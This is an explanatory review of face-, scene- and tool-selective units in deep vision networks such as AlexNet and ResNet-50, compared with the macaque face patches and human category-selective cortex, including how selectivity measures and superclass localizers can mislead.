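# Face-selective units in deep vision networks and the primate face-patch system

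## Face areas in the brain and units in a network

Parts of the primate visual cortex respond more strongly to faces than to any other kind of image. In macaque monkeys, they form a series of small regions, called face patches, along each temporal lobe (the part of the brain beneath the temple). In humans, the best known is the fusiform face area. Deep vision networks are layered computer models that engineers train to name what a photograph contains. In their late layers, a small share of the units (simulated neurons) also respond more to faces than to other images, even when no one has trained the network to label faces.

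Neuroscientists began using these networks as models of the visual cortex around 2014, after finding that activity in the upper layers predicted the responses of real neurons rather well. Faces make a good test of such models because the macaque face system is unusually well documented. In *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas*, Raman and Hosoya (2020) reran four published monkey experiments on network units, using the same kinds of images. Such a comparison covers more than whether the units and neurons both prefer faces.

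### Face neurons and face patches

Object recognition in monkeys depends on the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a large region of the temporal lobe. In the early 1970s, Charles Gross discovered neurons there that fire for faces, but he reported that they were randomly scattered. About thirty years later, Doris Tsao, then a graduate student at Harvard, showed faces and objects to a monkey in a brain scanner and found several patches that responded selectively to faces. As Tsao recounts in Scientific American's *How the Brain Reads Faces*, many people objected that scanners measure blood flow, and that a patch might hold only slightly more face neurons than the tissue around it. So she and Winrich Freiwald lowered an electrode into one of the patches and recorded from individual cells. *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells* (2006) reports that 97% of the neurons that responded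 to images were strongly face-selective.

Further scanning raised the count to six patches in each hemisphere, in similar places across animals. The patches are named for their positions. From back to front, they are posterior lateral (PL), middle lateral (ML), middle fundus (MF), anterior fundus (AF), anterior lateral (AL) and anterior medial (AM). They are strongly connected. When Tsao's group stimulated one patch with a tiny current, the other patches became active but the surrounding cortex did not.

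In *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, Freiwald and Tsao (2010) investigated why the brain would need six face patches, using 200 photographs of 25 people, each in eight head orientations, including the back of the head. Cells in ML and its neighbour MF behaved alike, and most responded to particular views. One example cell fired only for left profiles. Cells in AL showed mirror symmetry, meaning that a cell that fired for a left profile fired almost as much for a right one. Of 215 AL cells, 92 responded at least twice as strongly to one of the full profiles as to a frontal face. In those cells, the response to the less effective profile was still 92% as strong as the response to the other.

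Activity in AM depended strongly on the person shown and only slightly on the viewpoint. For example, the pattern of activity across AM cells for individual 7 in left profile was closer to the pattern for the same person looking up than to the pattern for individual 12 in left profile. Some cells responded to only two of the 25 people, from nearly every angle. The monkeys had never met any of these people, so AM must have some general way of linking different views of a new face.

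| Patch | Effect of head orientation | Face-selective cells | Cells tuned to identity | Average delay of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML/MF | Cells respond to specific views | 97% | 19% | 88 ms |
| AL | Cells treat mirror-image views alike | 86% | 45% | 104 ms |
| AM | Cells respond across almost all views | 89% | 73% | 124 ms |

The delays suggest an order of processing. AM lags ML by more than twice as long as AL does, and Freiwald and Tsao's simplest explanation is a relay from ML through AL to AM. But a single forward pass probably doesn't explain all of the processing, since information about identity kept building up in AL and AM after the first response. Neuroscientists still dispute what a face cell encodes, which matters for any comparison with a network.

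### The human regions, and what fMRI measures

Most of what researchers know about the equivalent human regions comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active tissue uses more oxygen, but its blood supply rises by proportionally more, typically two to four times as much, so the blood there contains less deoxygenated haemoglobin. The scanner detects this change and produces one value for each voxel, a small block of tissue that holds hundreds of thousands of cells. A voxel that responds weakly to faces might contain a few cells that respond strongly to them or a great many that respond weakly.

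The fMRI signal, which depends on blood oxygen, mostly tracks the firing of neurons, but there are exceptions. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron responses* (2025) compared the two in neighbouring tissue in two patients with epilepsy and found that category-selective signals and firing rates rose and fell together. However, *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025) reports that the fMRI signal can move in the opposite direction from oxygen use. A strong, repeatable preference for one category is therefore much more reliable evidence of what neurons are doing than a small rise or fall in the signal.

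Three human regions meet that standard. *Functional specificity in the human brain* (Kanwisher, 2010) describes them as present in more or less the same place in virtually every healthy person, and as responding about twice as strongly to their preferred category as to anything else. For example, the scanner signal might rise by 2% for the preferred category and by 1% for others.

The fusiform face area (FFA), on the underside of the brain, responds to photographs of strangers, to cartoon faces and to the faces of cats. In scans of high enough resolution, its response to every other kind of object tested has been at most half its response to faces. The parahippocampal place area (PPA) responds to scenes, especially their spatial layout. Epstein and Kanwisher (1998), in *A cortical representation of the local visual environment*, found that an empty room activated it as strongly as the same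 room with furniture, and over twice as strongly as the furniture alone on a blank background. The extrastriate body area (EBA), on the side of the brain, responds equally to a hand, a whole body and a stick figure.

Tools have no single brain region as clearly defined as the face areas. *A 7T fMRI investigation of hand and tool areas* (2024) located tool-preferring areas on both the side and the underside of the visual cortex, partly overlapping with areas that prefer hands. Even outside the overlap, the tool areas responded more to hands than to faces, and in the left hemisphere they also responded more to hands than to other objects. *Selective activations and functional connectivities to the sight of faces, scenes, body parts* (2024) found that tool responses spread even more widely, with some in motion-sensitive regions and early visual cortex. A network unit that prefers tools therefore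 has a less definite counterpart in the brain than one that prefers faces.

It is also unclear which human face region corresponds to which macaque patch. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025) describes two competing pairings. One matches ML to the occipital face area, a human region behind the FFA, and AL to the FFA. The other matches ML to the rear part of the FFA and AL to the front part.

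### An image's path through AlexNet

The standard network for these comparisons is AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2012. Every current image model outperforms it, but it has few layers, and neuroscientists still use it. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) chose one of its layers to describe their images, on the grounds that its fit to IT neurons is representative of a large class of networks.

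The network receives a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. The first convolutional layer, conv1, holds 96 filters. Each filter is a template of 11 by 11 pixels whose numbers, called weights, are learned in training. The network lays the template over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds up the products. Then it moves the template four pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. One filter may give large sums at vertical edges, and another may give them where green meets red.

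Every sum then passes through a simple function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

The rectified linear function (ReLU) leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing. Like a neuron's firing rate, a unit's output cannot fall below zero.

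Max pooling follows conv1, conv2 and conv5. It keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of a feature matters less. Layers conv2 to conv5 each filter the output of the layer before. A conv2 filter combines edges and colours, and a conv5 filter combines the more complex features built by earlier layers, over a large part of the picture. Conv5 has 256 filters, each applied at every position on a coarse 13 by 13 grid.

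The units in the next layers are not arranged in a grid. Each of the 4,096 units in fc6 ("fc" for fully connected) takes a weighted sum of the entire pooled output of conv5, and each of the 4,096 units in fc7 does the same with the output of fc6. The final layer has 1,000 units, one for each category the network can assign, and a last calculation turns their values into probabilities.

The difference between a unit and a channel causes confusion when papers report counts. A channel is one filter together with its results at every position in the image, and a unit is the result at one position. Conv5 therefore has 256 channels but 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units, and the 169 units in each channel share the same weights. The distinction does not apply to fc6 and fc7.

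The meaning of "unit" varies between papers. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined 233 conv5 "units", meaning filters. Raman and Hosoya treated each position in a filter's output as a separate unit, and in the early layers of one large network they had so many face-selective units that they sampled 30,000. Percentages of face-selective units from these two kinds of count can't be compared directly. With a set of centred portraits, for example, a filter could easily pass a face test in the middle of the grid of positions and fail it in the corners.

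AlexNet learned its weights from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. It was trained only to assign a high probability to the correct label, and nobody specified what any hidden unit should respond to. About 120 of the categories are dog breeds. Human faces appear in many of the photographs, such as those of people holding fish or wearing hats, but because no category is "face", a face-selective unit in AlexNet must come from something that helped the network predict other labels. The dogs' heads are an obvious candidate.

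### Localizers

Researchers use a localizer to find both face-selective tissue in the brain and face-selective units in a network. They show a fixed set of images from several categories, record every response, and keep whatever responds most to faces. In human fMRI this takes a short scan, after which researchers can measure the region under any new condition. Freiwald and Tsao used 128 images, 16 in each of eight categories that included human faces, bodies, fruit, gadgets and scrambled patterns. For their networks, Raman and Hosoya used 50 frontal faces and 50 objects, with a blank image as the baseline.

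Some voxels or units will score high on a given set of images by luck, so picking the top scorers and reporting their scores on that same set will overstate their selectivity. For this reason, Kanwisher insists on measuring the size of a preference with data not used in the selection.

A localizer's results also depend on the images it uses. All the faces in Freiwald and Tsao's localizer looked straight ahead, so many AL cells that prefer profiles seemed not to be face-selective. Some of the most specialized cells in AM did not respond at all, because the set included none of the people they respond to. The choice of non-face images matters just as much, since a unit that responds more to faces than to fruit and gadgets may respond no more to faces than to animals.

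### Three measures of selectivity

After the localizer comes a rule for deciding which responses count. The most common one is the face selectivity index (FSI). If F is a unit's mean response to faces and O its mean response to non-faces, then

FSI = (F − O) / (F + O)

A unit that averages 6 for faces and 2 for objects has an FSI of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. Equal responses give 0, and no response to objects gives 1. The usual threshold is 1/3, which corresponds to a 2:1 ratio. It comes from an old convention for single neurons, which *Individual differences in cortical face selectivity predict behavioral performance in face recognition* states as a response at least twice as great for the preferred category as for any other. The convention is stricter than the index because it compares faces with each other category separately, while the index averages all non-faces together.

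The formula also assumes that responses are not negative. Raman and Hosoya subtracted each unit's response to the blank image, which can make an average response negative. They therefore set the FSI to 1 for any unit whose average response was above baseline for faces and below it for objects, and to −1 for the reverse.

*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports mean indices of 0.63 and 0.64 for recording sites in the ML patches of two monkeys, a ratio of more than 4:1. Shi and colleagues selected the 126 most face-selective of the 4,096 units in AlexNet's fc6, whose indices ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, or about 1.6:1 to 2.7:1. The comparison is rough because the image sets differed, but some of these 126 units fell short of the 2:1 rule.

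Papers also differ on whether cells suppressed by faces count as face-selective. Freiwald and Tsao included them. Without them, the shares in the table above drop to 90% for ML/MF, 62% for AL and 79% for AM. Raman and Hosoya required an FSI above 1/3, which excludes every suppressed unit.

The FSI takes no account of how much responses vary from image to image. The measure d-prime (d′) does, by dividing the difference between the means by the typical spread:

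d′ = (F − O) / √(½(σ_F² + σ_O²))

Here σ_F and σ_O are the standard deviations of the responses to faces and to objects. The unit with means of 6 and 2 has an FSI of 0.5 whatever its standard deviations are, but its d′ depends on them. If both are 8, d′ is only 0.5 and the responses to faces and objects overlap heavily. If both are 2, d′ is 2 and the responses overlap much less.

A third option is a t-test, which asks whether a difference as large as the one observed would be unlikely if faces and objects really drew equal responses. The usual cut-off is a probability below 0.05. Unlike the other two measures, the t statistic grows with the number of images. When the two spreads are equal,

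t = d′ × √(nm / (n + m))

for n faces and m objects. With 16 faces and 80 other images, a d′ of 0.5 gives a t of about 1.8, just short of significance. With the 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects that Shi and colleagues showed one of their monkeys, even a d′ of 0.08 would pass. A t-test therefore shows that a preference is probably real, and it may still be tiny.

Shi and colleagues used all three measures in one paper. They selected neurons with a d′ of at least 0.2 for most analyses and with a t-test for reconstructing faces from neural activity, and they selected AlexNet units with the FSI. Only 54.5% of their ML cells were face-selective by the d′ rule, far below the earlier 97%. They attributed the gap mainly to their probes, which pick up many weakly driven neurons and often extended beyond the patch. The term "face-selective" is hard to interpret without knowing the test, the threshold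 and the images used.

### Five claims in the word "mirror"

The statement that face-selective units "mirror" the face patches combines at least five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that face-selective units exist in the network. Localizer tests can settle this if the images are varied enough to rule out a preference for something that merely accompanies faces. Changing the training then shows where the units come from. If they also appear in a network trained without any images of faces, or in one with random weights, then learning about faces did not produce them.

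A stronger claim is that the units share the tuning of face neurons, meaning that they respond in the same way to differences among faces. Researchers have used neural recordings to test this in two ways. In what Raman and Hosoya call the tuning approach, they show the units the images from a monkey experiment and check whether the units produce the same tuning curves as the neurons. In the fitting approach, they find the weighted sum of many units that best predicts the response of a real neuron or, with fMRI, a voxel. Fitting works with any images, but a good prediction depends on both the network and the fitted weights, so it doesn't show that any single unit behaves like a face cell. Raman and Hosoya cite a case in which the population responses of IT and of a network's top layer looked strikingly different before fitting and very similar after it.

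People also claim that the layers match the patches in order, so that an image passes through ML-like, AL-like and AM-like stages. Testing this requires comparing several layers with several patches, preferably on several properties of each patch, since a layer might resemble ML in its response to head orientation but not in its response to face shape. Mirror symmetry is a useful marker because Freiwald and Tsao found it in AL but not in ML. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (2024) looks for the same property in networks. Monkey recordings provide more direct evidence about the order than human fMRI does, as long as it is unsettled which human regions correspond to which macaque patches.

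Selectivity alone can't show that the units do the same job as the face areas, because a cell or unit may respond to faces without anything downstream using the response. The evidence has to come from interfering with the cells or units. Tsao's group trained monkeys to report whether two faces shown in succession were the same, and found that electrically stimulating a face patch made them report identical faces as different. Stimulation didn't affect their judgements of many other objects, though it did affect a few roundish ones such as apples. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* (2017) manipulated the face patch ML while monkeys searched natural scenes for faces and objects. The equivalent in a network is a lesion, which means setting the chosen units to zero and measuring which tasks suffer. A fair test also lesions the same number of other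 units separately, since any large enough lesion will do some harm.

The last claim, that face-selective units cluster in space, is meaningless for AlexNet's fc6 and fc7 because their units have no positions. Shuffling all 4,096 units in either layer, along with their connections, would leave the network's outputs unchanged. Convolutional units have positions, but only in the image, and the order of the channels is also arbitrary. To test the claim, researchers have to build topographic networks, which give each unit a place on a simulated sheet and train neighbours to respond alike, and then check whether face-selective units form patches. Even in the brain, how compact a patch must be is a matter of degree. Kanwisher allows that the FFA may turn out to be several nearby regions, and thinks it would still count as one system, though less so the more those regions interleave with tissue that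 does something else.

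## What late-layer units prefer: faces, places and tools

Several research groups have found face-selective units in the late layers of networks trained on ordinary photographs, so the weakest of the five claims is well supported. Units that prefer places are also easy to find. There is much less evidence on tools, and it suggests that "tool" units respond to inanimate objects in general.

### A brain localizer applied to AlexNet

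Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, took a localizer that neuroscientists use on people in scanners and applied it to AlexNet. They had trained the network on ImageNet without using the labels. Their training method, Barlow Twins, makes two distorted versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it differently or changing its colours, and feeds both to the network. Let C_ij be the correlation, across a batch of photographs, between output i for the first version and output j for the second. Training pushes these correlations towards

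C_ij = 1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise

The first condition makes each output respond alike to both versions of a photograph. The second stops different outputs from duplicating each other. As a result, the network represents each photograph differently from the rest. Nothing in the procedure refers to faces or any other category, so labels can't explain a face-selective unit in this network. The choice of photographs might explain one, since people assembled ImageNet to illustrate its categories, many of which are dog breeds.

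The fLoc localizer contains 288 grey-scale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled ones. Prince and colleagues recorded every unit's response to every picture, one layer at a time, and counted each position in a convolutional layer as a separate unit. For each unit, they ran five t-tests comparing its responses to faces with its responses to each of the other five image types. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded significantly more to faces in all five tests. They set the threshold with a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. They found scene, body and word units in the same way.

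This test is stricter than the FSI in one respect: a unit that responds equally to faces and bodies can still have a high FSI, but it would fail here. In another respect the test is lenient. With 288 pictures in each of two categories, the formula linking t to d′ becomes

t = 12 × d′

and a t of 2, roughly the usual cut-off before any correction, needs a d′ of only 0.17. Most of the units did far better than that. The face units had an average t of 9.3, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8 if the figure comes from comparisons between pairs of categories. That is a clear preference, though the responses to faces and to other pictures still overlap a good deal. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* uses the same localizer but requires a t above 7 in every comparison, or a d′ of nearly 0.6.

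Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words became more common with depth. The rank correlation between a layer's position in the network and its total share of selective units was 0.81. The correlation between position and the average strength of the units' selectivity was 0.92, where 1 would mean that every layer exceeded the one before. In fc6, 35.7% of units were selective, with separate groups for all four categories, though 14.6% of the units in an untrained copy also passed the test for selectivity.

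A unit could pass the selectivity test because of something peculiar to the fLoc images, which are all grey and include only cars and guitars as objects. Prince and colleagues therefore showed the network 400 colour images, 80 each of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, with a much wider range of objects than in fLoc. The fc6 units selected using fLoc still responded most to their preferred categories, unlike those in the untrained copy.

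They also tried the old 2:1 rule, which selected more units than the t-tests in some layers and fewer in others. But the two groups of units had very similar average responses to new images, so the choice of test affects how many face-selective units a network seems to have much more than whether it has any.

### Counting the units

Some of the apparent selectivity in early layers is probably spurious. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) tested eight ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet by a different self-supervised method. They picked candidate face and scene units at four depths with one set of images, then tested them on two others, fLoc and the colour images from Prince and colleagues. At the last depth, the face units as a group preferred faces to every other category in all eight networks, and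 the scene units preferred scenes. Candidates from the earlier depths failed this test. They may have responded to a simpler feature, such as a particular kind of curve, that was more common in the first set of faces than in the others. Because Janini and Cichy averaged over each group, some individual units at the last depth might also fail on new images.

The share of face-selective units varies widely between studies. Van Dyck and Dobs (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity*, found the highest share, up to about 12% of the units in a layer. They also used fLoc, but trained AlexNet with labels on Ecoset, a collection of photographs meant to be closer to what people see in daily life. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, found only about 2% in a late layer of a label-trained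 ResNet-50. They also found that the share of selective units rose with depth at first, then fell in the later layers.

| Study | Network and training | Face units | Place units | Body units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Dyck and Dobs (layer with the most) | AlexNet, Ecoset labels | about 12% | not reported | about 2% |
| Janini and Cichy (last stage) | Eight ResNet-50s, ImageNet without labels | 3.6% | 3.2% | not tested |
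| Lu and Wang (late layer) | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

Differences between the networks explain only part of this spread, because the tests differ too. Lu and Wang took their pictures from fLoc but left out the objects, so a unit that responded more to cars than to faces could still count as face-selective. Janini and Cichy compared faces only with objects and scenes when picking candidates, but they used a much stricter significance threshold (0.001) for each comparison.

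A larger share of face units doesn't mean sharper selectivity either. Lu and Wang trained their ResNet-50 further, this time also requiring it to produce a numerical summary of a caption for each image. The share of face units in the same layer rose from 2.0% to 7.0%, but their preference for faces weakened on average.

There were fewer body units than face units in both networks where the two were counted separately, and Prince and colleagues also found very few body units. The human brain, by contrast, has extensive body-selective areas. Prince and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may show too few poses and social interactions for a network to develop more body units.

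### What face units respond to

A unit that passes a face test may also respond strongly to bodies. Van Dyck and Dobs looked for such units, calling a unit "mixed" if it preferred faces to everything except bodies, and bodies to everything except faces. About 2% of units were mixed, roughly as many as were body-selective.

Van Dyck and Dobs then showed the network 300 new images of faces, bodies and objects. The face, body and mixed units kept their preferences, but when the researchers plotted each fc6 unit by how strongly it preferred faces and how strongly it preferred bodies, the units lay along a continuum. A significance test divides this continuum into the three categories. A slight preference for faces over bodies makes a unit "face-selective" if it reaches significance and "mixed" if it doesn't, so a localizer with more pictures would presumably reclassify some mixed units as face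 units.

The mixed units carried detailed information about both faces and bodies. Van Dyck and Dobs trained simple classifiers on the responses of equal-sized groups of units. One was trained to distinguish 100 people, with ten photographs of each. In the middle and late layers, it did better with face or mixed units than with body or unselective units. Another was trained to identify six body parts, such as arms and legs. In the middle layers, it did better with body or mixed units, though this result rests on only 12 to 16 pictures of each body part. Both results show that the responses contain this information but don't establish whether the network uses it.

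The faces in localizers are usually photographs of human faces. Janini and Cichy tested their eight networks more broadly, with 5,152 images in 40 conditions, many of them borrowed from classic experiments on the FFA. The face units consistently responded more to animal faces than to objects. They also responded more to buildings, food and household items in which people see illusory faces than to similar items without them.

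Cartoon faces gave a different result. The human FFA responds more to line drawings of faces than to objects, but the face units did so in only one network, and in four networks they preferred the objects. The FFA also responds to pictures of eyes alone. Face units preferred eyes to objects in four networks and objects to eyes in three.

Part of the preference for faces seems to come from simpler features. In every network, the face units responded more to rounded objects and textures than to angular ones. They also preferred animals to objects, even after Janini and Cichy made the pictures unrecognisable to people while keeping much of their texture. A unit with these preferences will respond strongly to a photographed face but may respond weakly to a simple, recognisable line drawing of one.

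The strong response to animal faces is unsurprising in networks that learned from ImageNet. Malakhova (2018), in *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks*, tested the filters of VGG16, a label-trained network with more layers than AlexNet, on 300 internet images of human faces, dogs, cars and objects that look like faces. She took each filter's highest response anywhere in the image, rescaled it, and calculated each category's share of the filter's total response, which showed that there were more dog filters than face filters.

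A simple explanation is that ImageNet has labels for many dog breeds but none for faces. A filter that responds to a certain muzzle or ear directly helps VGG16 tell breeds apart, whereas a face filter can help only indirectly, when VGG16 is classifying something else.

Malakhova's count is rough, however. She reports a threshold of 0.01 for calling a filter selective, but a filter that responded equally to four equal-sized categories would score 0.25 for each. If the threshold applies directly to that score, almost any active filter would pass. The explanation based on the labels is plausible, but the ratio of dog filters to face filters could change under a stricter test.

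Even a strong preference for one kind of animal can turn out to be a preference for a texture. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, found an example in mixture-of-experts networks, whose later layers exist in several parallel versions, called experts. A small gating network sends each image to two of them. They trained the networks without labels and measured the preferences of whole experts, each of which contains many units. One expert seemed selective for deer on a test set with ten categories. When shown photographs from THINGS, which covers 1,854 kinds of object, it responded most strongly to grainy, finely textured pictures of many different objects.

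Tangtartharakul and Storrs did not use a face localizer, so their results can't show whether any expert was face-selective. The results do show that a preference found with ten categories can disappear when there are thousands, and fLoc has fewer than ten. When the researchers retrained the networks from ten different random starting points, the division that recurred most reliably was the broad one between animate and inanimate things.

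### Places

The same tests find scene-selective units. The scenes in fLoc are houses and hallways. Janini and Cichy had chosen their scene units with a broader set of indoor and outdoor views, and these units preferred both houses and hallways to every other kind of picture in fLoc.

Janini and Cichy tested in three ways whether the scene units, like the PPA, respond mainly to spatial layout:

- The units responded more to empty rooms than to the same walls and floors rearranged into a meaningless jumble.
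- They responded more to empty rooms than to a single piece of furniture.
- When the alternative was four pieces of furniture on a plain background, the units preferred the empty room in only three of the eight networks. In four they preferred the furniture.

In the 32 people Janini and Cichy scanned, the PPA responded more to the empty room in all three comparisons. Scene units are therefore sensitive to layout, but they respond more to objects than the PPA does.

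The training images may be responsible. Janini and Cichy found that, in a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 34.6% showed a space large enough to move around in, but only 0.2% showed an empty room. It is perhaps more surprising that the units had any preference for empty rooms. The sample may also help explain why the units responded less to very large spaces, such as arenas and warehouses, than to medium and small ones. Large spaces made up 7.7% of the sample, compared with 10.2% for medium and 16.7% for small.

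Photographs also link places with the things found in them. Most pictures of polar bears contain ice, and a network that has to attach one label to each picture can use the ice as evidence for "polar bear" without separating the animal from its background. Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023), in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, studied how this affects a network's responses. They used pictures of six animals and of the six settings where they usually appear, such as gorillas and jungle, or clownfish and anemones. The animals were shown against neutral backgrounds that gave no clue to their usual settings.

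Bracci and colleagues analyzed similarity matrices rather than single units. They measured how similar each layer's responses were to every pair of pictures, then compared the results with two predictions. The first was that animals would resemble other animals and scenes would resemble other scenes. The second was that each animal would resemble its own setting, so that a polar bear would be close to ice. In all four label-trained networks they tested, including AlexNet, the first prediction fitted best in the middle to late layers and the second in the last ones.

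Animals and scenes remained separate throughout the higher visual areas of the human brain. A slight pairing of animals with their settings appeared only in frontal and parietal regions, which support goals and decisions. The last layers of the networks mix objects with places in a way that Bracci and colleagues didn't find in the parahippocampal place area (PPA).

To find out where the mixing came from, they trained new copies of AlexNet on images, controlling how often each kind of object appeared with the same kind of background. The table shows how well fc7's similarity matrix fits the second prediction, measured as a transformed correlation where 0 means no relation.

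| Regularity of object and background in training | Fit of the "animal resembles its setting" prediction in fc7 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 |
| 58% | 0.20 |
| 83% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.32 |

The pairing was absent when the backgrounds were uninformative and grew as the backgrounds became more reliable. The networks were also more accurate with complete regularity (0.85) than in the other conditions (below 0.72).

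A "scene unit" in fc7 might respond to ice partly because ice helped the network to label polar bears, and it might then respond to polar bears too. This is a conjecture, since Bracci and colleagues did not examine single units. An ordinary localizer, with images of icy landscapes, cars and guitars but no polar bears, would not detect the effect, and the unit would count as scene-selective.

Training on scene labels doesn't necessarily make a network's responses more like those of the PPA. Bracci and colleagues compared two copies of another network, GoogLeNet, one trained to name objects and the other to name scenes. Half of their settings were open views that a person could move through, such as seashores, and half were close-ups, such as leaves. This difference accounted for the responses of the human PPA better than the alternatives they tried, but that was not true for any layer of the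 scene-trained network. With only six settings, the test is narrow, but the result fits the idea that naming a place and finding a way through it require different information.

### Tools

None of the localizer studies described so far could have found a tool-selective unit, because none had a separate tool condition. The objects in fLoc are cars and guitars, and Janini and Cichy used a general mix of objects. Nearly all the direct evidence on tools comes from one research group at the University of Trento.

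Cortinovis, Hebart and Bracci (2025), in *Comparing Object Selectivity in Visual Cortex and Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, used 200 images of whole bodies, hands, tools, objects that people handle but don't use as tools (such as glasses and plates), and objects too large to handle (such as hot-air balloons). They scanned three people over six sessions each and located one area that preferred bodies, one that preferred hands and one that preferred tools. They then ran the images through five versions of a topographic network, an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet without labels, and studied the 25 units most selective for each category in its last topographic layer.

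For each area and each group of units, they calculated an index with the same form as the FSI and counted how many of the 25 images that drew the strongest responses belonged to the preferred category.

| Preferred category | Index in cortex | Index in network | Share of top 25 images, cortex | Share of top 25 images, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 0.56 | 0.44 | 84% | 68% |
| Hands | 0.57 | 0.41 | 76% | 52% |
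| Tools | 0.42 | 0.25 | 72% | 48% |

The network was less selective than the cortex for all three categories, and least selective for tools. An index of 0.25 means that the tool units responded about 1.7 times as strongly to tools as to everything else, compared with about 2.4 times in the human tool area. Their preference for tools over the other inanimate objects was not statistically significant. Most of their apparent selectivity came from responding weakly to bodies and hands.

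Cortinovis and colleagues also scrambled the pictures to see which features the units depended on. One method disrupted each object's overall shape but left it identifiable from its local texture. The body and hand units kept their preferences, with indices of 0.28 and 0.35, and the tool units again did not separate tools from other objects. With a harsher method that made the objects unidentifiable, the index was 0.23 for bodies, 0.11 for hands and only 0.04 for tools.

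A larger set of experiments in Cortinovis's doctoral thesis, *Action-Related Organization of Object Representations in Human Visual Cortex and Topographic Models*, leads to the same conclusion. He tested the same kind of network with faces, bodies, hands, tools and two other classes of inanimate object. He matched the tools and the other objects for shape and orientation, so that a unit couldn't single out tools just because they tend to be long and thin. Among the 50 most selective units for each category, the face, body and hand units each responded most to their own category, but the tool units responded about equally to tools and the other two classes of object.

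He appears to have used the same images to choose these units and to measure their selectivity. That normally exaggerates selectivity, so his failure to find any for tools is more convincing.

The thesis also describes a pattern in the brain that the networks lacked. On the lateral surface of the human visual cortex, the response to objects depends on what people do with them. Tools, which people hold and use to act on other things, drew the strongest response, followed by objects that people only hold. The tool area also overlapped with the hand area. In the topographic network, hand-selective units overlapped with tool-selective units no more than with units selective for other objects that people handle.

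Cortinovis took an ordinary ResNet-50 trained to recognise actions and compared its similarity matrices with people's judgements of how far each object serves to act on something else. The two were not significantly related in any layer.

Tools may be harder to tell apart from other objects than faces or hands are. Cortinovis and colleagues point out that inanimate objects resemble one another more in appearance and meaning. Lack of exposure is a less likely explanation, since ImageNet has categories for hammers and screwdrivers. But the single-unit results all come from one network design, and the direct comparison with the brain involved three people. Even in people, how selective a tool area looks depends on what the tools are compared with, so a firm answer for networks will require localizers that compare tools with many other kinds of object.

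## How tests built on broad categories mislead

"Tool" is a superclass, a broad category that pools narrower classes such as hammers, saws and screwdrivers. So are "animal" and the "object" category that many face localizers use for comparison. A superclass test averages a unit's responses over the whole category, so a unit can appear to prefer tools even if it barely responds to most of them. Tests on voxels have the same weakness, and some of the clearest examples come from brain research.

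### One subclass can carry the average

Suppose a researcher shows an imaginary unit ten classes of tools and twenty classes of other things, with the same number of pictures in each class. The unit responds 10 to hammers and 1 to each of the other nine tool classes, so its mean response to tools is (10 + 9) / 10 = 1.9. Among the non-tools, it responds 4.6 to violins and 0.6 to each of the other nineteen classes, which gives a mean of (4.6 + 11.4) / 20 = 0.8. With tools in the place of faces, the selectivity index is

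(1.9 − 0.8) / (1.9 + 0.8) = 0.41

This is above 1/3, so the unit passes the 2:1 test as a tool unit. But it responds over four times as strongly to violins as to nine of the ten kinds of tool. Perhaps it responds to a long handle with something wider at the end.

| Classes in the test | Mean for tools | Mean for non-tools | Index | Passes the 2:1 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All thirty | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.41 | Yes |
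| All except hammers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.11 | No |
| All except violins | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.52 | Yes |
| All thirty, plus ten more tool classes that each draw a response of 1 | 1.45 | 0.8 | 0.29 | No |

The unit is the same in every row, and only the researcher's choice of pictures differs.

A t-test can exaggerate the evidence further if it counts each picture as a separate observation. Suppose there are 30 classes with ten pictures each, and the unit responds equally to all ten pictures in a class. A t-test on the 300 pictures gives a t of about 4, which is highly significant. If each class counts as one observation, t falls to 1.2, which is not significant. Counting by class is appropriate for a claim about tools in general, because the claim has to hold for kinds of tool that weren't in the test.

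The remedy is to treat classes as the sample, publish the mean for each one, and check that the result survives the removal of any single class. Researchers can also measure directly how far one subclass stands out. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) does this for CIFAR100, a collection of photographs whose 100 classes form 20 superclasses of five. The "flowers" superclass, for example, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. As *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) defines the measure, a unit's selectivity for subclass i within its superclass is

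(μ_i − μ_rest) / (σ_i + σ_rest)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's values before the ReLU, and "rest" means the other members of the superclass. The measure was meant to show whether networks trained only on superclass labels still separate the subclasses, but it would also expose the hammer unit.

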